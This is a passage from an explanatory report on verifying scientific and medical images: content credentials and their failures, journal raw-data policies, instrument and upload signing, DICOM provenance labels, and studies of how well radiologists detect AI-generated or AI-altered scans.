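Some online platforms strip metadata to save bandwidth or protect privacy, which also removes the credential. ORI advises authors to send original, full-resolution files directly to journals or to repositories that preserve metadata. As a backup for stripped files, C2PA allows the signer to store a copy of the credential online and put an invisible watermark in the picture that points to it. This method is poorly suited to data images because the watermark changes the measured pixel values, so a laboratory would have to keep an unmarked copy for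 its measurements. Software can also search for the stored credential by the picture's general appearance, which doesn't change the pixels, but such a search finds near matches as well as exact ones. C2PA recommends that a person review the result, which would be essential for blots because they look so alike.

Adoption is incomplete, and a credential needs support from the instrument, the editing program and the journal. If half of each supported credentials, independently of the others, only one figure in eight would have an unbroken record that the journal could read. ORI suggests that authors ask journals whether their submission systems check credentials.

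Credentials describe an edit but not the reason for it. ORI wants experts to use the record to aid their own review. In the micrograph example, an expert would at least know to ask about the corner.

The fourth limit is the hardest to fix. A credential belongs to a file, so somebody can photograph a fake picture and present the photograph as original work. If the camera signs its files, the photograph will have a valid credential, because the camera did take it. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers raised the same objection to Reference Image, a mode on the iPhone 18 Pro that signs data at the sensor under Apple's own system instead of C2PA's.

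Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution*, which requires a $24.99 annual licence, can check whether the camera recorded a three-dimensional subject or a flat screen. This could help with clinical photographs of a wound or a swollen joint. It would do little for a western blot, because the membrane is also flat. Sony also warns that its report doesn't verify claims about what a photo shows.

### The Nikon Z6 III flaw

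On 27 August 2025, Nikon released an update that let its Z6 III camera sign photographs under the C2PA standard. Nikon aimed the service mainly at media organisations and others who need a high level of trustworthiness. Within about a week, the photographer Adam Horshack had found a flaw that let the camera sign a picture it hadn't taken. Nikon confirmed a problem on 4 September and announced the next day that it had suspended the service, as reported in PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025).

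Horshack later got the camera to sign an AI-generated image of a pug flying an aeroplane. Nikon then invalidated every certificate it had issued and emailed users that the credentials on their images were "no longer valid and cannot be used as proof of provenance", as quoted in PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025).

Revoking the certificates was the right response, but it also invalidated the credentials of every genuine photograph signed with them. A time stamp can normally keep a credential valid if the picture was signed before a key was stolen, but it couldn't help here because the flaw had existed since the service began. If the same happened to a laboratory camera, every figure signed with it would lose its credential at once, and researchers would have to rely on their original files and notebooks.

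The revocation didn't fully work either, because Horshack found that common checking tools didn't test by default whether Nikon had revoked a certificate. They still accepted his forgeries unless he turned the test on. Nikon couldn't change the default setting because other developers maintain the tools, so Horshack asked the developers of one of them to make the test automatic.

The service was still disabled a year later, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026). The list of changes in the camera's next update, which Nikon Rumors published in October in *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released* (2026), doesn't mention the service.

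The flaw was in one company's camera, not in the mathematics of signatures. C2PA distinguishes its specification from the products that use it, and has a testing programme meant to catch faulty ones. That distinction is fair for engineers, but a journal editor sees only whether the viewing software accepts the file, and for a time such software accepted the pug image.

### Identity, location and privacy

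A detailed record of a picture can compromise the privacy of the person who took it. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a review by a non-profit research group, points out that credentials can include precise locations and details about the creator. Other systems can connect to these credentials and link a file to a commercial or government identity. Some creators want their names permanently attached to their work, but others have good reasons to stay anonymous.

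C2PA tells product makers to let people choose whether to include such information and allows users to redact some of it. The World Privacy Forum doubts that this is enough. A company can build a product that overrides the choice, users can't redact some kinds of data, and C2PA admits in its analysis of possible harms that redacted information may sometimes remain accessible. It also admits that governments or others could abuse the system.

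A credential might reveal an author's name to a reviewer who isn't supposed to know it. The time, place and photographer's name recorded in a clinical photograph's credential might together identify the patient. Journals and hospitals could remove these details before sharing a file, but they would need software that declares the redaction properly. If they stripped out all the metadata, they would lose the whole credential.

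### Real images that appear fake

Young and colleagues worry about "reversal" attacks, which manipulate these signals to make a synthetic image appear authentic or an authentic one appear synthetic. Someone who wanted to discredit a genuine scan or blot could try to get a checking tool to label it as AI-generated. Such an attack would be damaging because many people would trust the label over the scientist's denial.

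Microsoft helped to found C2PA, so its researchers have no obvious motive to exaggerate the weaknesses. They still favour credentials, and see the most promise in combining a secure credential with a watermark that can recover it. They recommend that public tools show only high-confidence results and mark where in a picture an edit took place. Marking the location would help with mixed images. "AI-edited" alone could make a reader dismiss a whole blot, whereas an outline around an edited label in the margin would show that nobody had recorded an AI edit to the bands.

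They also conclude that an ordinary offline camera can't support high-confidence results, because its owner has too much control over the device that signs the images. The camera would need a secure enclave, a protected part of the hardware that keeps the keys and the signing process out of the owner's reach. This requirement is important in research, where the person with the strongest motive to forge an image may also run the instrument.

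### Should a missing credential count against an author?

ORI responds to re-photographed fakes by encouraging a culture in which a missing credential "is viewed with skepticism and triggers further scrutiny". This scrutiny is useful because a forger could otherwise leave out the credential, and the system would only verify images from honest people. The policy would also give laboratories and manufacturers a reason to adopt credentials. But it wouldn't catch a forger who photographed a fake with a signing camera, because that file would have a credential.

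A missing credential is stronger evidence of forgery when more honest authors have credentials. The table assumes that 100 of 10,000 blots are forged and that no forger gets a credential.

| Genuine blots with a credential | Genuine blots without one | Forged blots without one | Chance that a blot without one is forged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9,405 | 100 | 1.1% |
| 50% | 4,950 | 100 | 2.0% |
| 90% | 990 | 100 | 9.2% |
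| 99% | 99 | 100 | 50% |

When few instruments sign their files, a missing credential is almost no evidence of forgery. Even at 90% adoption, about ten honest blots would come under suspicion for every forged one. The honest blots would be spread unevenly across science, with many coming from laboratories that can't afford to replace an old but working imager. Others would come from authors whose software dropped the record, whose camera maker revoked its certificates, or who removed personal details to protect a patient. Young and colleagues also warn that genuine media may lose credibility because it lacks provenance data, and want more research on how to prevent this.

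The policy's fairness depends mostly on what "further scrutiny" involves. A request for the original file is a small burden for a laboratory that keeps its files, and the file would reveal more about the image than the credential does. A misconduct inquiry or an unexplained rejection would punish people for owning old equipment. Journals could reduce the unfairness further by asking everyone for original files, including authors with valid credentials, since the Nikon camera also signed fake images.

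An editor could also consider which instrument produced the image. If a paper lists a microscope that signs every image, a missing credential needs an explanation. An instrument built in 2012 could not have produced a credential, but a forger could falsely claim to have used one that old, so an editor who excuses a missing credential should still ask for the original file.

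## Keeping, signing and submitting original files

Comparing a figure with its original file can expose an edit made with any software, but only if the laboratory has kept the file and someone requests and examines it.

Checking an image against its original can be quick when the file is available. On PubPeer, a reader asked for the uncropped version of a blot in a *Nature Cell Biology* paper because it had some unexpectedly sharp transitions. An author posted the uncropped blot and the original film, with the relevant area outlined on the film. The uncropped blot was already in the source data published with the article, but the reader had missed it when searching the supplementary files.

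### Which journals ask for originals

PLOS has one of the clearest rules. Since July 2019, *PLOS ONE* and *PLOS Biology* have required authors to provide the original images behind every blot and gel they report. According to PLOS's *making strides in research reporting* (2021), image problems often surface only after publication, when authors struggle to find the files on old computers. The current rule, in PLOS's *Data Availability*, also covers four newer journals and lets authors provide the images after the first submission. The Cell Press entry in the table comes from a summary of journal rules on Bioradiations, a website of the instrument maker Bio-Rad.

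| Journals | What authors provide | When | Who can look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six PLOS journals | Original, uncropped images of all blots and gels | After first submission, before publication | Editors first, then readers |
| *Molecular Brain* | Uncropped blots and gels, tissue images and the numbers behind graphs | Before publication, as a condition of acceptance | Readers, with exceptions for confidential data |
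| Nature Portfolio | Unprocessed blots | With the accepted paper | Readers |
| Cell Press | Uncropped blots and gels, plus unedited files on request | With the supplementary data | Readers, and whoever requests the unedited files |

These rules are strictest for blots. For other images, such as stained tissue or brain scans, PLOS asks only for sample image data, so an author who altered one micrograph might never have to show the original.

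Access to a file also doesn't guarantee that anyone compares it with the figure. One editor-in-chief told Jones that their journal requires unmodified blots specifically for this comparison, but warned against creating "huge amounts of bureaucracy". A learned society with several image-heavy journals was moving more slowly because its fields use many kinds of data. For now, it only encourages authors to post their files.

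### What happened when an editor asked

Tsuyoshi Miyakawa's 2020 editorial, *No raw data, no science*, is the best-known account of requests for raw data. As editor-in-chief of *Molecular Brain*, he handled 180 manuscripts between 2017 and September 2019. He returned 41 of them before peer review and asked for the raw data, including pictures of entire blot membranes with size markers.

Authors withdrew 21 of the 41 manuscripts without sending any data. They resubmitted the other 20, and Miyakawa rejected 19 because the data were insufficient. Nine of these had only partial data or none, and in seven the data didn't match the reported results. Of 18 manuscripts with western blots, 11 lacked size markers or whole membranes. Two contained duplicated images or improper cutting and pasting. The one remaining manuscript went to reviewers, and the journal published it.

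Other journals later published 14 of the 40 failed manuscripts. Twelve of these papers appeared in journals that required or recommended sharing raw data with readers on request, so Miyakawa asked the authors for the data behind one figure. Ten didn't reply. One sent a single sample per condition when there should have been six. Another refused because the data contained new findings, although the request was only for images of blot membranes. Miyakawa concluded that a promise to share data after publication means little, and *Molecular Brain* began requiring deposits in March 2020.

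The 40 failures out of 41 can't show how many authors had invented their data. Miyakawa requested data only when results looked "too beautiful to be true", for example when a small experiment had very short error bars. Nobody requested data for the other 139 manuscripts, so there is no way to know how many would also have failed. The request also called for exact p-values and statistical corrections, and some authors may have found it easier to try another journal. Miyakawa estimates that more than a quarter of all 180 manuscripts may have involved fabrication, but the estimate comes from Twitter polls in which researchers guessed at the rate.

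The mismatched files are the strongest part of the evidence, because an author who sends data that contradict the paper has at least made a serious mistake, while one who withdraws may just be busy.

*Blind spots on western blots* (Kroon, Breuer and colleagues, 2022) examined 551 papers from July 2021 in leading neuroscience and cell biology journals. More than 90% showed only cropped blots. The supplements had no unprocessed version of any cropped blot in 81% of neuroscience papers and 92% of cell biology papers. Only 7% of neuroscience papers and 2% of cell biology papers had full-length blots in their supplements.

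These figures don't measure compliance, because many journals had no such requirement. Kroon and colleagues found too few files to judge reliably how usable they are, but saw that authors had often cropped the supposed source images too. Some laboratories cut the membrane itself into strips before adding antibodies, so no full-length image ever existed.

Kroon and colleagues suggest naming each file after its figure, panel and protein, and drawing a red box around the part that the paper shows. With files labelled this way, the PubPeer reader would not have had to search. They doubt that new journal guidelines alone will achieve much, because earlier ones had little effect on reporting. They also suggest using software to screen manuscripts for missing information.

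### When the original is forged too

Comparing the figure with the original file is reliable only if that file is what the instrument produced. Suppose an author erases the faint band from the full-size file and then prepares the figure from the altered file in the normal way. The editor subtracts the figure from the file and finds no difference. An author could also have an image model generate an entire membrane, complete with size markers and untidy edges, and crop the figure from that image.

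A careless forger may leave clues in the file. Many image models return 8-bit pictures with at most 256 levels per colour channel, while a blot imager may save 16-bit files with 65,536 levels of grey. If the forger only converts a grey 8-bit picture to 16 bits, the picture still uses at most 256 of those levels, with regular gaps between them. But the forger can hide this clue by adding a little random noise, which fills the gaps.

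The instrument's own file is harder to fake than an exported copy. Reeves-McLaren compares two files from a laboratory X-ray machine that measures crystal structure. The exported file is two columns of numbers, which someone with generative AI can fake within minutes. The machine's own file also records the tube voltage, detector type, scan settings and time, which users can't routinely edit. A journal that accepts a bare TIFF loses this protection. STM's *Newsroom* says many integrity investigations find gaps in the metadata of microscope images, which limit what anyone can verify.

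Asking for related files makes forgery even harder. Other exposures of the same membrane must show the same bands at different strengths, and a repeat experiment must look similar but have different grain, though a patient forger can still produce files that meet both requirements.

### Signing at the instrument

An instrument that signs each image when saving it would close most of this gap. Jones's 2024 report for STM examined whether this is feasible, using desk research and interviews with nine people from publishing, research, technology and microscope companies. It concluded that the technology already exists and that the main obstacles are organisational.

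In Jones's design, software on the instrument signs each image and its metadata with a private key that even the instrument's users can't see, and the journal's software checks the signature. The instrument's certificate could also state its model and location, so an editor might notice that the microscope belongs to a different university or that the image dates from after the supposed experiment.

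The signature covers only the file the instrument produces. An editor still has to compare that file with the figure and decide whether the author's description explains the differences. Jones suggests that laboratories could eventually also record and certify every processing step, perhaps through electronic notebooks, which drug companies already use widely.

#### Whose signatures should an editor trust?

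An editor needs a reliable list of which keys belong to which instruments, and Jones considers several ways to maintain one.

Each manufacturer could supply a checking program with its own certificates built in. This is simple for users, but an editor would need a different program for each brand.

A trusted organisation could instead run a central database for all brands. The Royal Microscopical Society already lists British microscopy facilities and their instruments, though software can't yet query the list. A central database would benefit from its host's reputation, but someone would have to keep it up to date, and a single attack or failure could affect every journal.

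Jones prefers to spread the certificates among many organisations, such as universities, publishers and national microscopy societies. These organisations could use the Handle system, which the DOIs that identify research papers also use. A Handle has two parts. The system looks up the first part in a global registry to find the organisation responsible, which uses the second part to find the individual record. An editor's software could find a microscope's certificate this way, whichever organisation stored it.

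The report also considers a blockchain, a shared record that no single organisation controls. It would be hard to alter unnoticed, but Jones doesn't recommend it because it can be slow and use a lot of energy, and because ordinary certificates are well established.

#### The checker for blot imagers

Cytiva, a laboratory equipment company, already sells blot imagers that work with such a check. Its free program, *Image integrity checker*, tests whole folders of images and produces a report for authors to attach to a submission. The program supports the Typhoon scanner and ImageQuant 800 camera lines, if they run recent enough control software.

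Cytiva describes the check as a SHA-256 fingerprint, or hash, embedded in the file. Jones reports that the images also carry digital signatures, without which a hash can't stop a forger, and that the program comes with Cytiva's certificates. Jones regards the system as a proof of concept because it is proprietary and journals need one that works for every manufacturer.

Cytiva also promotes the program as a way to save storage. Shared folders fill up with copies as people join and leave a laboratory. The program shows which files are originals, so staff can delete the rest. Researchers who don't care about journal checks may still find this useful.

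#### Why few instruments sign their files

Manufacturers are waiting for their customers to agree on a standard. A representative of one microscope company told Jones that it had followed community initiatives for 10 or 15 years and there were still no standards. The company wants clear guidelines before it spends money on development. Journals can't reasonably require signatures that few instruments produce, so each side has a reason to wait for the other. Jones recommends a joint working group to write the standard and show that there is demand for it.

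Researchers have little time and distrust new paperwork. Jones argues that signing must therefore happen automatically and bring them some immediate benefit. One senior researcher liked the idea of tracing any picture back to its raw image, as long as it didn't create a lot of administration.

Publishers need software that checks signatures in batches, and their systems must not damage the files. For example, a 2025 Scholarly Kitchen post about content credentials invited readers to inspect the credentials of its own illustration, but the blog's publishing software had removed them.

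Some data also come from homemade or analogue instruments, which have no manufacturer to add a signature. Many older commercial instruments will remain in use for years, so a requirement for signed images could shut out poorer laboratories. As a fallback, Jones suggests a repository that certifies images when researchers upload them, but acknowledges that this is less secure.

### Signing on upload

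STM has since turned that fallback into its main proposal. Joris van Rossum, in *Trust and Integrity*, a presentation from April 2026, sets out four steps:

1. A researcher sends the image to a secure repository.
2. The repository signs the image on arrival and stores it. The principal investigator, who leads the research group, may also certify it.
3. The researcher submits the manuscript with a link to the signed image.
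4. The editor requests the signed image and compares it with the figure.

This works with any instrument that can export a file, so manufacturers don't have to do anything. But the repository signs whatever it receives, so an AI-generated blot would also get a valid signature. The signature proves only that this exact file existed when it was uploaded. The principal investigator's certification makes someone accountable, though that person may have seen only the file.

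| | Unsigned file sent on request | File signed on upload | File signed at the instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the file changed? | Unknown | Not since upload | Not since capture |
| When did it exist? | By the time the author sent it | By the upload date | By the capture date, if the instrument's clock is right |
| Did a particular instrument make it? | Only the metadata can suggest this | Only the metadata can suggest this | Yes, if the key and software are secure |
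| Was the sample what the author says? | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Does it work with old instruments? | Yes | Yes | Only if the maker can update them |

An upload signature is more useful the sooner the file is uploaded after the experiment. If a researcher uploads a blot on the day of the experiment and submits the paper eight months later, any forgery in the file must have been made before most of the analysis. A researcher who waits until the evening before submission has had eight months to alter the file. Journals could ask for prompt uploads, or laboratories could connect the instrument's computer to the repository so that files upload automatically.

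At present, an author whose figure comes under suspicion years later can generate an "original" to match it. Under STM's scheme, even a late upload would already have committed the author to a particular file, so investigators could ignore any replacement.

The pilot doesn't appear to have begun. The Scholarly Kitchen reported in March 2025 that STM was exploring one, and van Rossum wrote "We are preparing a pilot" in slides from April 2026. There was no public notice of a launch as of early December 2026. STM closed its working group on image manipulation in March 2026, according to its *Image Integrity* page. That group dealt mainly with detection software, and van Rossum presented the upload scheme a month later, so the closure doesn't mean STM has dropped the scheme.

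### Authentic but unrepresentative

Some researchers think this effort is misdirected, because signing an image only proves that the laboratory obtained its best-looking result, not that the result is typical. Papers usually print one "representative" blot, and everyone Jones interviewed with research experience had seen people manipulate images to some degree. The senior scientist who described a published blot as the atypical product of three months' work also told Jones that anyone who judges a paper's claims by its blots is "daft".

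Selecting which images to report can by itself produce convincing evidence for an effect that doesn't exist. Suppose a blot has a 10% chance of appearing to show the effect by accident. A researcher who runs it 20 times has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of getting at least one such image, and that image would pass every check in the table above.

One authentic image can't establish a result, but it doesn't follow that forged images are harmless. The same scientist told Jones that a faked image can be a "canary in the coal mine", warning of poor practice elsewhere in the laboratory. Readers can also give a selected picture less weight if the paper reports how often the experiment worked, but a fabricated picture may have no experiment behind it.

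Kroon and colleagues recommend publishing every repeat, because this shows that the data exist and lets readers judge whether the printed blot is typical. They had planned to count how many papers reported repeats properly, but gave up because the descriptions were too vague. A common phrase such as "All experiments were independently repeated 3 or more times" leaves unclear whether the blots were included, and whether a repeat means a new animal or a second measurement of the same one.

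In the 20-run example, a reader who saw all the blots would find about two that showed the effect and 18 that didn't. The author could still withhold the 18. Signatures would help only if the journal or an investigator could find out how many images the instrument had recorded, for instance from its log.

### The cost of keeping everything

Blots take up little space. A 16-bit image of 3,000 × 2,000 pixels takes up 12 megabytes before compression, so a paper with 30 blots and five exposures of each needs 1.8 gigabytes. A microscope film can be far larger. One with 16-bit frames of 2,000 × 2,000 pixels, recorded at 40 depths, in three colours and at 500 time points, takes up 480 gigabytes.

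Miyakawa argues that storage is no longer an excuse for most papers, but accepts that large datasets remain expensive to store and wants institutions, funders and publishers to build the storage together. Miyakawa's public database of mouse behaviour holds only the numbers, because there wasn't enough money or infrastructure to share the video. Reeves-McLaren points out that public repositories such as Zenodo and Figshare already accept raw files, and wants funders to make depositing them a condition of grants.

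Laboratories also need to keep files for a long time. Bik's survey included papers from 1995, and Bik reported most of the problems to journals in 2015. If laboratories had deleted their files ten years after publication, the originals for papers published before 2005 would have been gone by then. Journals can then take years to act, so an institution should stop any scheduled deletion once someone raises a concern. Depositing files at publication is safer than keeping them in a laboratory folder, because access doesn't depend on a student who may have left. PLOS keeps original blots from its papers available indefinitely.

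Bio-Rad's (2026) advice on documenting blots begins with archiving the original file. Some instruments save files in the manufacturer's own format, so a laboratory should keep both the original, with its metadata, and a copy in a standard format in case the manufacturer's software becomes unavailable.

Patient images can't always go into an open repository. C&RL News' *PLOS data policy* warns that clinical data may be traceable to a person even after anonymisation, and suggests that data access committees decide who may see the data. *Molecular Brain* allows exceptions if the authors explain them in the paper and the editors agree. STM's scheme could suit patient images better than open publication, since the editor requests the file from a secure repository. The hospital would still need permission to put the file there. Removing a patient's name after signing would also break the signature.

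Antibodies are expensive, and cutting a membrane into strips lets a researcher use less of each one. If a journal required a full-length version of every blot, poorer laboratories would have to buy more antibody or publish elsewhere. Kroon and colleagues propose that authors show at least one full-length repeat for each type of blot. This would reveal whether the antibody also sticks to other proteins, although the authors would choose which repeat to show. For the remaining blots, authors could submit uncropped pictures of the strips.

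## Images in patient records

A hospital stores the original scan in the patient's record and makes any processed versions from it, whereas a journal usually receives a finished figure and has to ask for the original file. An edited image should therefore be easier to check in a hospital, provided that nobody changed the scan before it reached the archive and that software labelled the processed versions correctly.

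### From the scanner to the radiologist's screen

A CT or MRI scanner turns its measurements into a stack of pictures and sends them over the hospital network as DICOM files. A central server, the picture archiving and communication system (PACS), stores the files and sends copies to the radiologist's workstation. Other programs may also process the images, for example to remove noise before they reach the PACS or to outline suspected tumours afterwards.

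Radiologists often change the brightness and contrast on their screens, but this normally affects only the display and not the stored pixel values, so the next doctor can choose other settings. An author who prepares a journal figure usually makes such adjustments permanent.

Besides the pixels, a DICOM file contains a long list of labelled fields. Under DICOM (2026), the field called Image Type begins with two labels. The first is ORIGINAL if the pixel values come from source data, or DERIVED if software calculated them from another image. The second is PRIMARY if the image came directly from the patient's examination, or SECONDARY if somebody created it later. Other fields can point to the source image, describe the processing and name the equipment involved. Here is how a hospital could record a scan and a copy that an AI program has denoised:

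| Field | Scan | Denoised copy |
|---|---|---|
| Image Type | ORIGINAL, PRIMARY | DERIVED, SECONDARY |
| Unique identifier | Number assigned at the scan | A new number |
| Source image | None | The scan's number |
| Description of processing | None | "Denoised with [program, version]" |
| Contributing equipment | The scanner | The AI program, as "processing equipment" |

Under DICOM, the standard for medical images, an edited copy of an image must have a new identifier if its pixels differ from the source in a way "expected to affect professional interpretation". Developers generally may not overwrite a stored image by sending an altered one under the original's identifier. DICOM's advice to developers of AI tools is that their output should probably also carry the labels DERIVED and SECONDARY.

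On their own, the labels ORIGINAL and DERIVED can show where in the process an AI model worked, but not how much of the picture it supplied. DICOM (2024) defines original MRI data as data reconstructed directly from the scanner's raw measurements, and defines original CT data similarly. By that definition, a trained model that reconstructs an image from the raw measurements produces an ORIGINAL image, while one that cleans up a finished picture produces a DERIVED one, though either could erase a small lesion.

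### Labels for synthetic and AI-processed scans

In March 2024, the DICOM committee approved a field for marking artificial images. DICOM's *Add Synthetic Data Flag* (2024) lets software record YES or NO for whether "some or all" of an image's content was made artificially instead of faithfully representing acquired data. YES therefore applies to a real scan with one generated tumour as well as a scan generated entirely by a model. If software makes a new image from one marked YES, it should mark the new image YES too.

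The committee mainly had in mind images for training AI and testing software. These files may closely imitate real ones, even listing a scanner and an X-ray voltage that were not used to make them. The flag lets honest developers prevent the files from being mistaken for real ones. But it is optional, and according to the proposal, anyone who inserted a fake image to misdirect a patient's care would ignore it.

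It is also unclear how the flag applies to images enhanced by a machine-learning model. A developer could argue that a denoised scan still faithfully represents the patient, while a critic could reply that the model supplied part of the detail. DICOM's definition of "processing equipment" explicitly includes applying an AI model, so software can record an AI program under that term even if this dispute is unresolved.

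A narrower proposal would record in more detail the use of software that manufacturers sell to reduce the bright and dark streaks metal implants cause in CT scans. According to DICOM's *Add metal artifact reduction metadata in CT* (2026), the standard had no explicit way to record that a scanner had used such software, or which algorithm it was. The proposal, which went to a ballot in January 2026, would add an optional yes-or-no field and an optional place for the algorithm's type, name and version, with "AI-Based" as one of the types. If the yes-or-no field were missing, a doctor still couldn't tell whether the software had changed the scan.

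The standard's rule for compression is a better template for such labels. Once software has marked an image as having lost detail through compression, no later program may reset the mark, even if it converts the image back to an uncompressed format. With a similar rule for learned enhancement, a doctor could see that a model had processed the image, however many programs had handled it since.

### Signatures that few scanners add

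Anyone who can rewrite a DICOM file can also rewrite its labels, so the standard has offered digital signatures since 2001. These work as described for content credentials. DICOM (2024) describes a "creator" signature, which the scanner can add when it makes the image and which can be used throughout the image's lifetime to check that the pixels haven't changed. The technician or doctor can add a separate "authorization" signature to approve the image. A manufacturer that supports creator signatures may add one to every image, but the standard doesn't require it.

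Hardly anyone seems to use digital signatures on medical images. *DICOM Structured Reporting and Cancer Clinical Trials Results* (2007) attributed this to the lack of a shared system for checking keys. Eichelberg, Kleber and Kämmerer (2020), in *Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging*, found that very few scanners could sign images. Manufacturers and hospitals were each waiting for the other to act first, like microscope makers and journals. This evidence is several years old, and a current count would be useful.

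Under DICOM (2026), each hospital decides how to issue and check the certificates for its signing keys, so one hospital may be unable to verify another's signatures. Certificates also expire, while patient records may have to be kept for decades. Eichelberg and colleagues consider it impractical to re-sign a whole archive every few years, and describe independent time stamps as one alternative. For scanners that can't sign images, they cite a proposal to connect a small computer that signs each image before passing it on.

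Signatures also work poorly when only some images have them, because someone who alters a signed scan can delete the signature, and the result looks like a scan from an older machine. DICOM (2024) outlines a partial remedy, in which the archive checks that it has received every image in an examination and then signs a list of them. Checking the images against this list later could reveal a missing or altered image, but not a change made before the archive compiled the list.

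Access logs have the same weakness. A good log permanently records who created, changed, viewed or sent each image, and DICOM has a standard format for the entries. If an employee replaces a scan in the archive, the log should show the account and the time. If somebody alters the scan between the scanner and the archive, the log shows only that an image arrived as usual. Eichelberg and colleagues warn that the log server is also an attractive target, so a hospital has to protect it as well as the images.

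Outsiders can reach some of these systems. In *Is That Really My X-Ray?*, Yaben, Elzer and colleagues (2026) scanned the internet and found 3,979 DICOM services that used no encryption and accepted connections without checking who was connecting. Of these, 1,551 had known flaws that an attacker could exploit remotely. The scan covered only systems visible from the internet, so it doesn't measure the share of all hospitals at risk.

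Attackers look for medical imaging systems. *DICOMHawk* (2026) describes decoy servers that researchers ran for 424 days, identifying six attackers on the imaging service and nine on the archive's web page. These counts don't show that anyone wanted to change a diagnosis, and stealing or locking up records is a more familiar crime than altering a scan.

### Seventeen radiologists and 264 X-rays

If labels and signatures are missing, the last check is a radiologist looking at the image. In March 2026, the journal *Radiology* published a test of that check with 17 radiologists from 12 centres in six countries, whose experience ranged from none to 40 years. The test used 264 X-rays, half of them real and half synthetic.

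Tordjman (2026) describes three phases. First, the radiologists rated the quality of 154 X-rays of various body parts and made diagnoses, without knowing what the study was about. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, had made 77 of the images. When the team asked whether anything seemed unusual, only seven of the 17 radiologists said that AI-generated images were present. The team then revealed the purpose and had the radiologists sort the images into real and synthetic. In the third phase, they sorted another 110 images, all chest X-rays, half of which came from RoentGen, a model Stanford researchers built to generate such images.

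| Who judged | ChatGPT images | RoentGen images |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists, mean | 75% (95% confidence interval 68–81%) | 70% (62–78%) |
| GPT-4o | 85% | AI models ranged from 52% to 89% |
| GPT-5 | 83% | |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 59% | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% | |

Guessing would have scored 50%. The difference between the radiologists' two averages could be due to chance (*P* = 0.07). On the ChatGPT images, individual radiologists scored between 58% and 92%. RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), the press release from the society that publishes the journal, also gives 62–78% as the radiologists' range on the RoentGen images. The study's abstract gives those figures as the confidence interval for the average, so individual scores may have varied more.

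Radiologists' years of experience made no difference, though specialists in bones and joints did better than other radiologists. GPT-4o was the best of the AI models at recognising images it had generated, but it missed some.

The radiologists also made diagnoses from the fakes, with about 92% accuracy on both real and synthetic images, according to JUCM, a journal for urgent care doctors. Synthetic fractures evidently looked real enough for doctors to diagnose them as fractures. Many of the radiologists had no reason to be on guard, since 76% hadn't known that tools like ChatGPT could make realistic X-rays (Blum, 2026, *AI-generated X-rays stump radiologists*).

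As with the blot detectors, most alarms would be false in a clinic, where almost every image is real. If one X-ray in 1,000 were fake and a radiologist correctly classified 75% of the fake X-rays and 75% of the real ones, only about one in every 330 X-rays flagged as fake would actually be fake.

The study tested wholly generated images, not edited real X-rays. Mickael Tordjman, the lead author, said the fakes often looked too perfect, with very smooth bones, unnaturally straight spines, overly symmetrical lungs and clean fractures that often ran through only one side of the bone. If somebody added a fracture to a real X-ray, the spine and lungs would be the patient's own, and most of these clues would be gone. Edited images might therefore be harder to detect than the results indicate. The team did its work between April and August 2025, and newer generators may not leave the same clues.

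AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images* reports a similar result from a separate study. That study used another image generator adapted to radiology and also compared real images with wholly synthetic ones.

Tordjman and colleagues recommend two technical safeguards. The first is an invisible watermark containing ownership or identity data, which the hospital would put into real images. (An AI company's watermark marks synthetic images instead.) The second is a cryptographic signature, linked to the technologist, that the system adds automatically when the machine captures the image. They also want training for doctors, and have published their fake images with a quiz.

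The signature looks more practical, since DICOM already has a place for it. A watermark is harder to delete, but it changes the pixels, and Eichelberg and colleagues say the loss of quality is usually unacceptable in medical images. Some researchers suggest hiding the watermark only in the background, but software can't reliably find the medically important region in every kind of image. A diagnostic AI trained on a mixture of marked and unmarked scans might also learn to recognise the watermark instead of the disease. And since no watermark standard exists, each hospital's watermark might need its own software to read it.

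### The 2019 experiment on altered lung scans

The best-known test of edited scans, *CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019), used an early image generator to add tumours to real CT scans of healthy lungs and remove them from the scans of cancer patients. Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, each diagnosed 80 scans without knowing that the researchers had altered 60 of them.

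| Scans | What the three radiologists concluded |
|---|---|
| 20 unaltered | Correct in 59 of 60 readings |
| 30 with tumours added | Cancer in 89 of 90 readings |
| 30 with tumours removed | No cancer in 81 of 90 readings |

One radiologist noticed some noise where a tumour had been, but nobody else reported anything abnormal about the images. A prize-winning AI program for lung cancer screening was wrong on 56 of the 60 altered scans.

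The team then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans. Knowing about it helped somewhat with added tumours, but hardly at all with removed ones. The radiologists still misdiagnosed 60% of the scans with additions and 87% of those with removals according to the paper's introduction, or 70% and 90% according to its results section.

One comparison suggests why generative editing made the difference. The team had a simpler program paste real tumours into ten healthy scans, then asked one of the radiologists to tell these from ten unaltered scans of cancer patients. The radiologist identified all ten, because the pasted tumours cut through airways and didn't match the grain of the surrounding image. But the radiologist also called three of the ten real scans fake, and would probably have been less suspicious on an ordinary working day.

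The 2019 experiment had only three readers and used fairly large tumours. It is also seven years old, so neither the generator nor the readers' habits are current. The 2026 study used newer generators but did not include edited images. Repeating the 2019 experiment with a current image editor would fill this gap. Research on detection software has continued. *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence* (2026) cites a 2025 dataset of medical deepfakes and MedForge, a 2026 detector designed to explain its decisions. Such tools would face the same problem as the radiologists if nearly every scan they checked were real.

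Mirsky and colleagues preferred signatures to detectors. Some suppliers of hospital archives offered signatures, but the team had never seen them in use. One supplier, with more than 2,000 installations, told the team that its hospitals didn't even encrypt their internal traffic because doing so was "not common practice".

In Diagnostic Imaging's *Avoiding Hacked DICOM Images*, Benoit Desjardins, a radiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, suggests checks that need no new equipment. A suspicious radiologist can look for the same finding in other views from the examination, in the quick positioning image that the scanner takes first, and in the patient's earlier scans. These comparisons would reveal contradictions if a forger had altered only one series of images. If every series had been altered, a new scan would still reveal the truth in most cases, because the forger can't change the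 patient's body. Journals may not have this option, because a paper's authors may no longer have the sample.

### Photographs of wounds and skin

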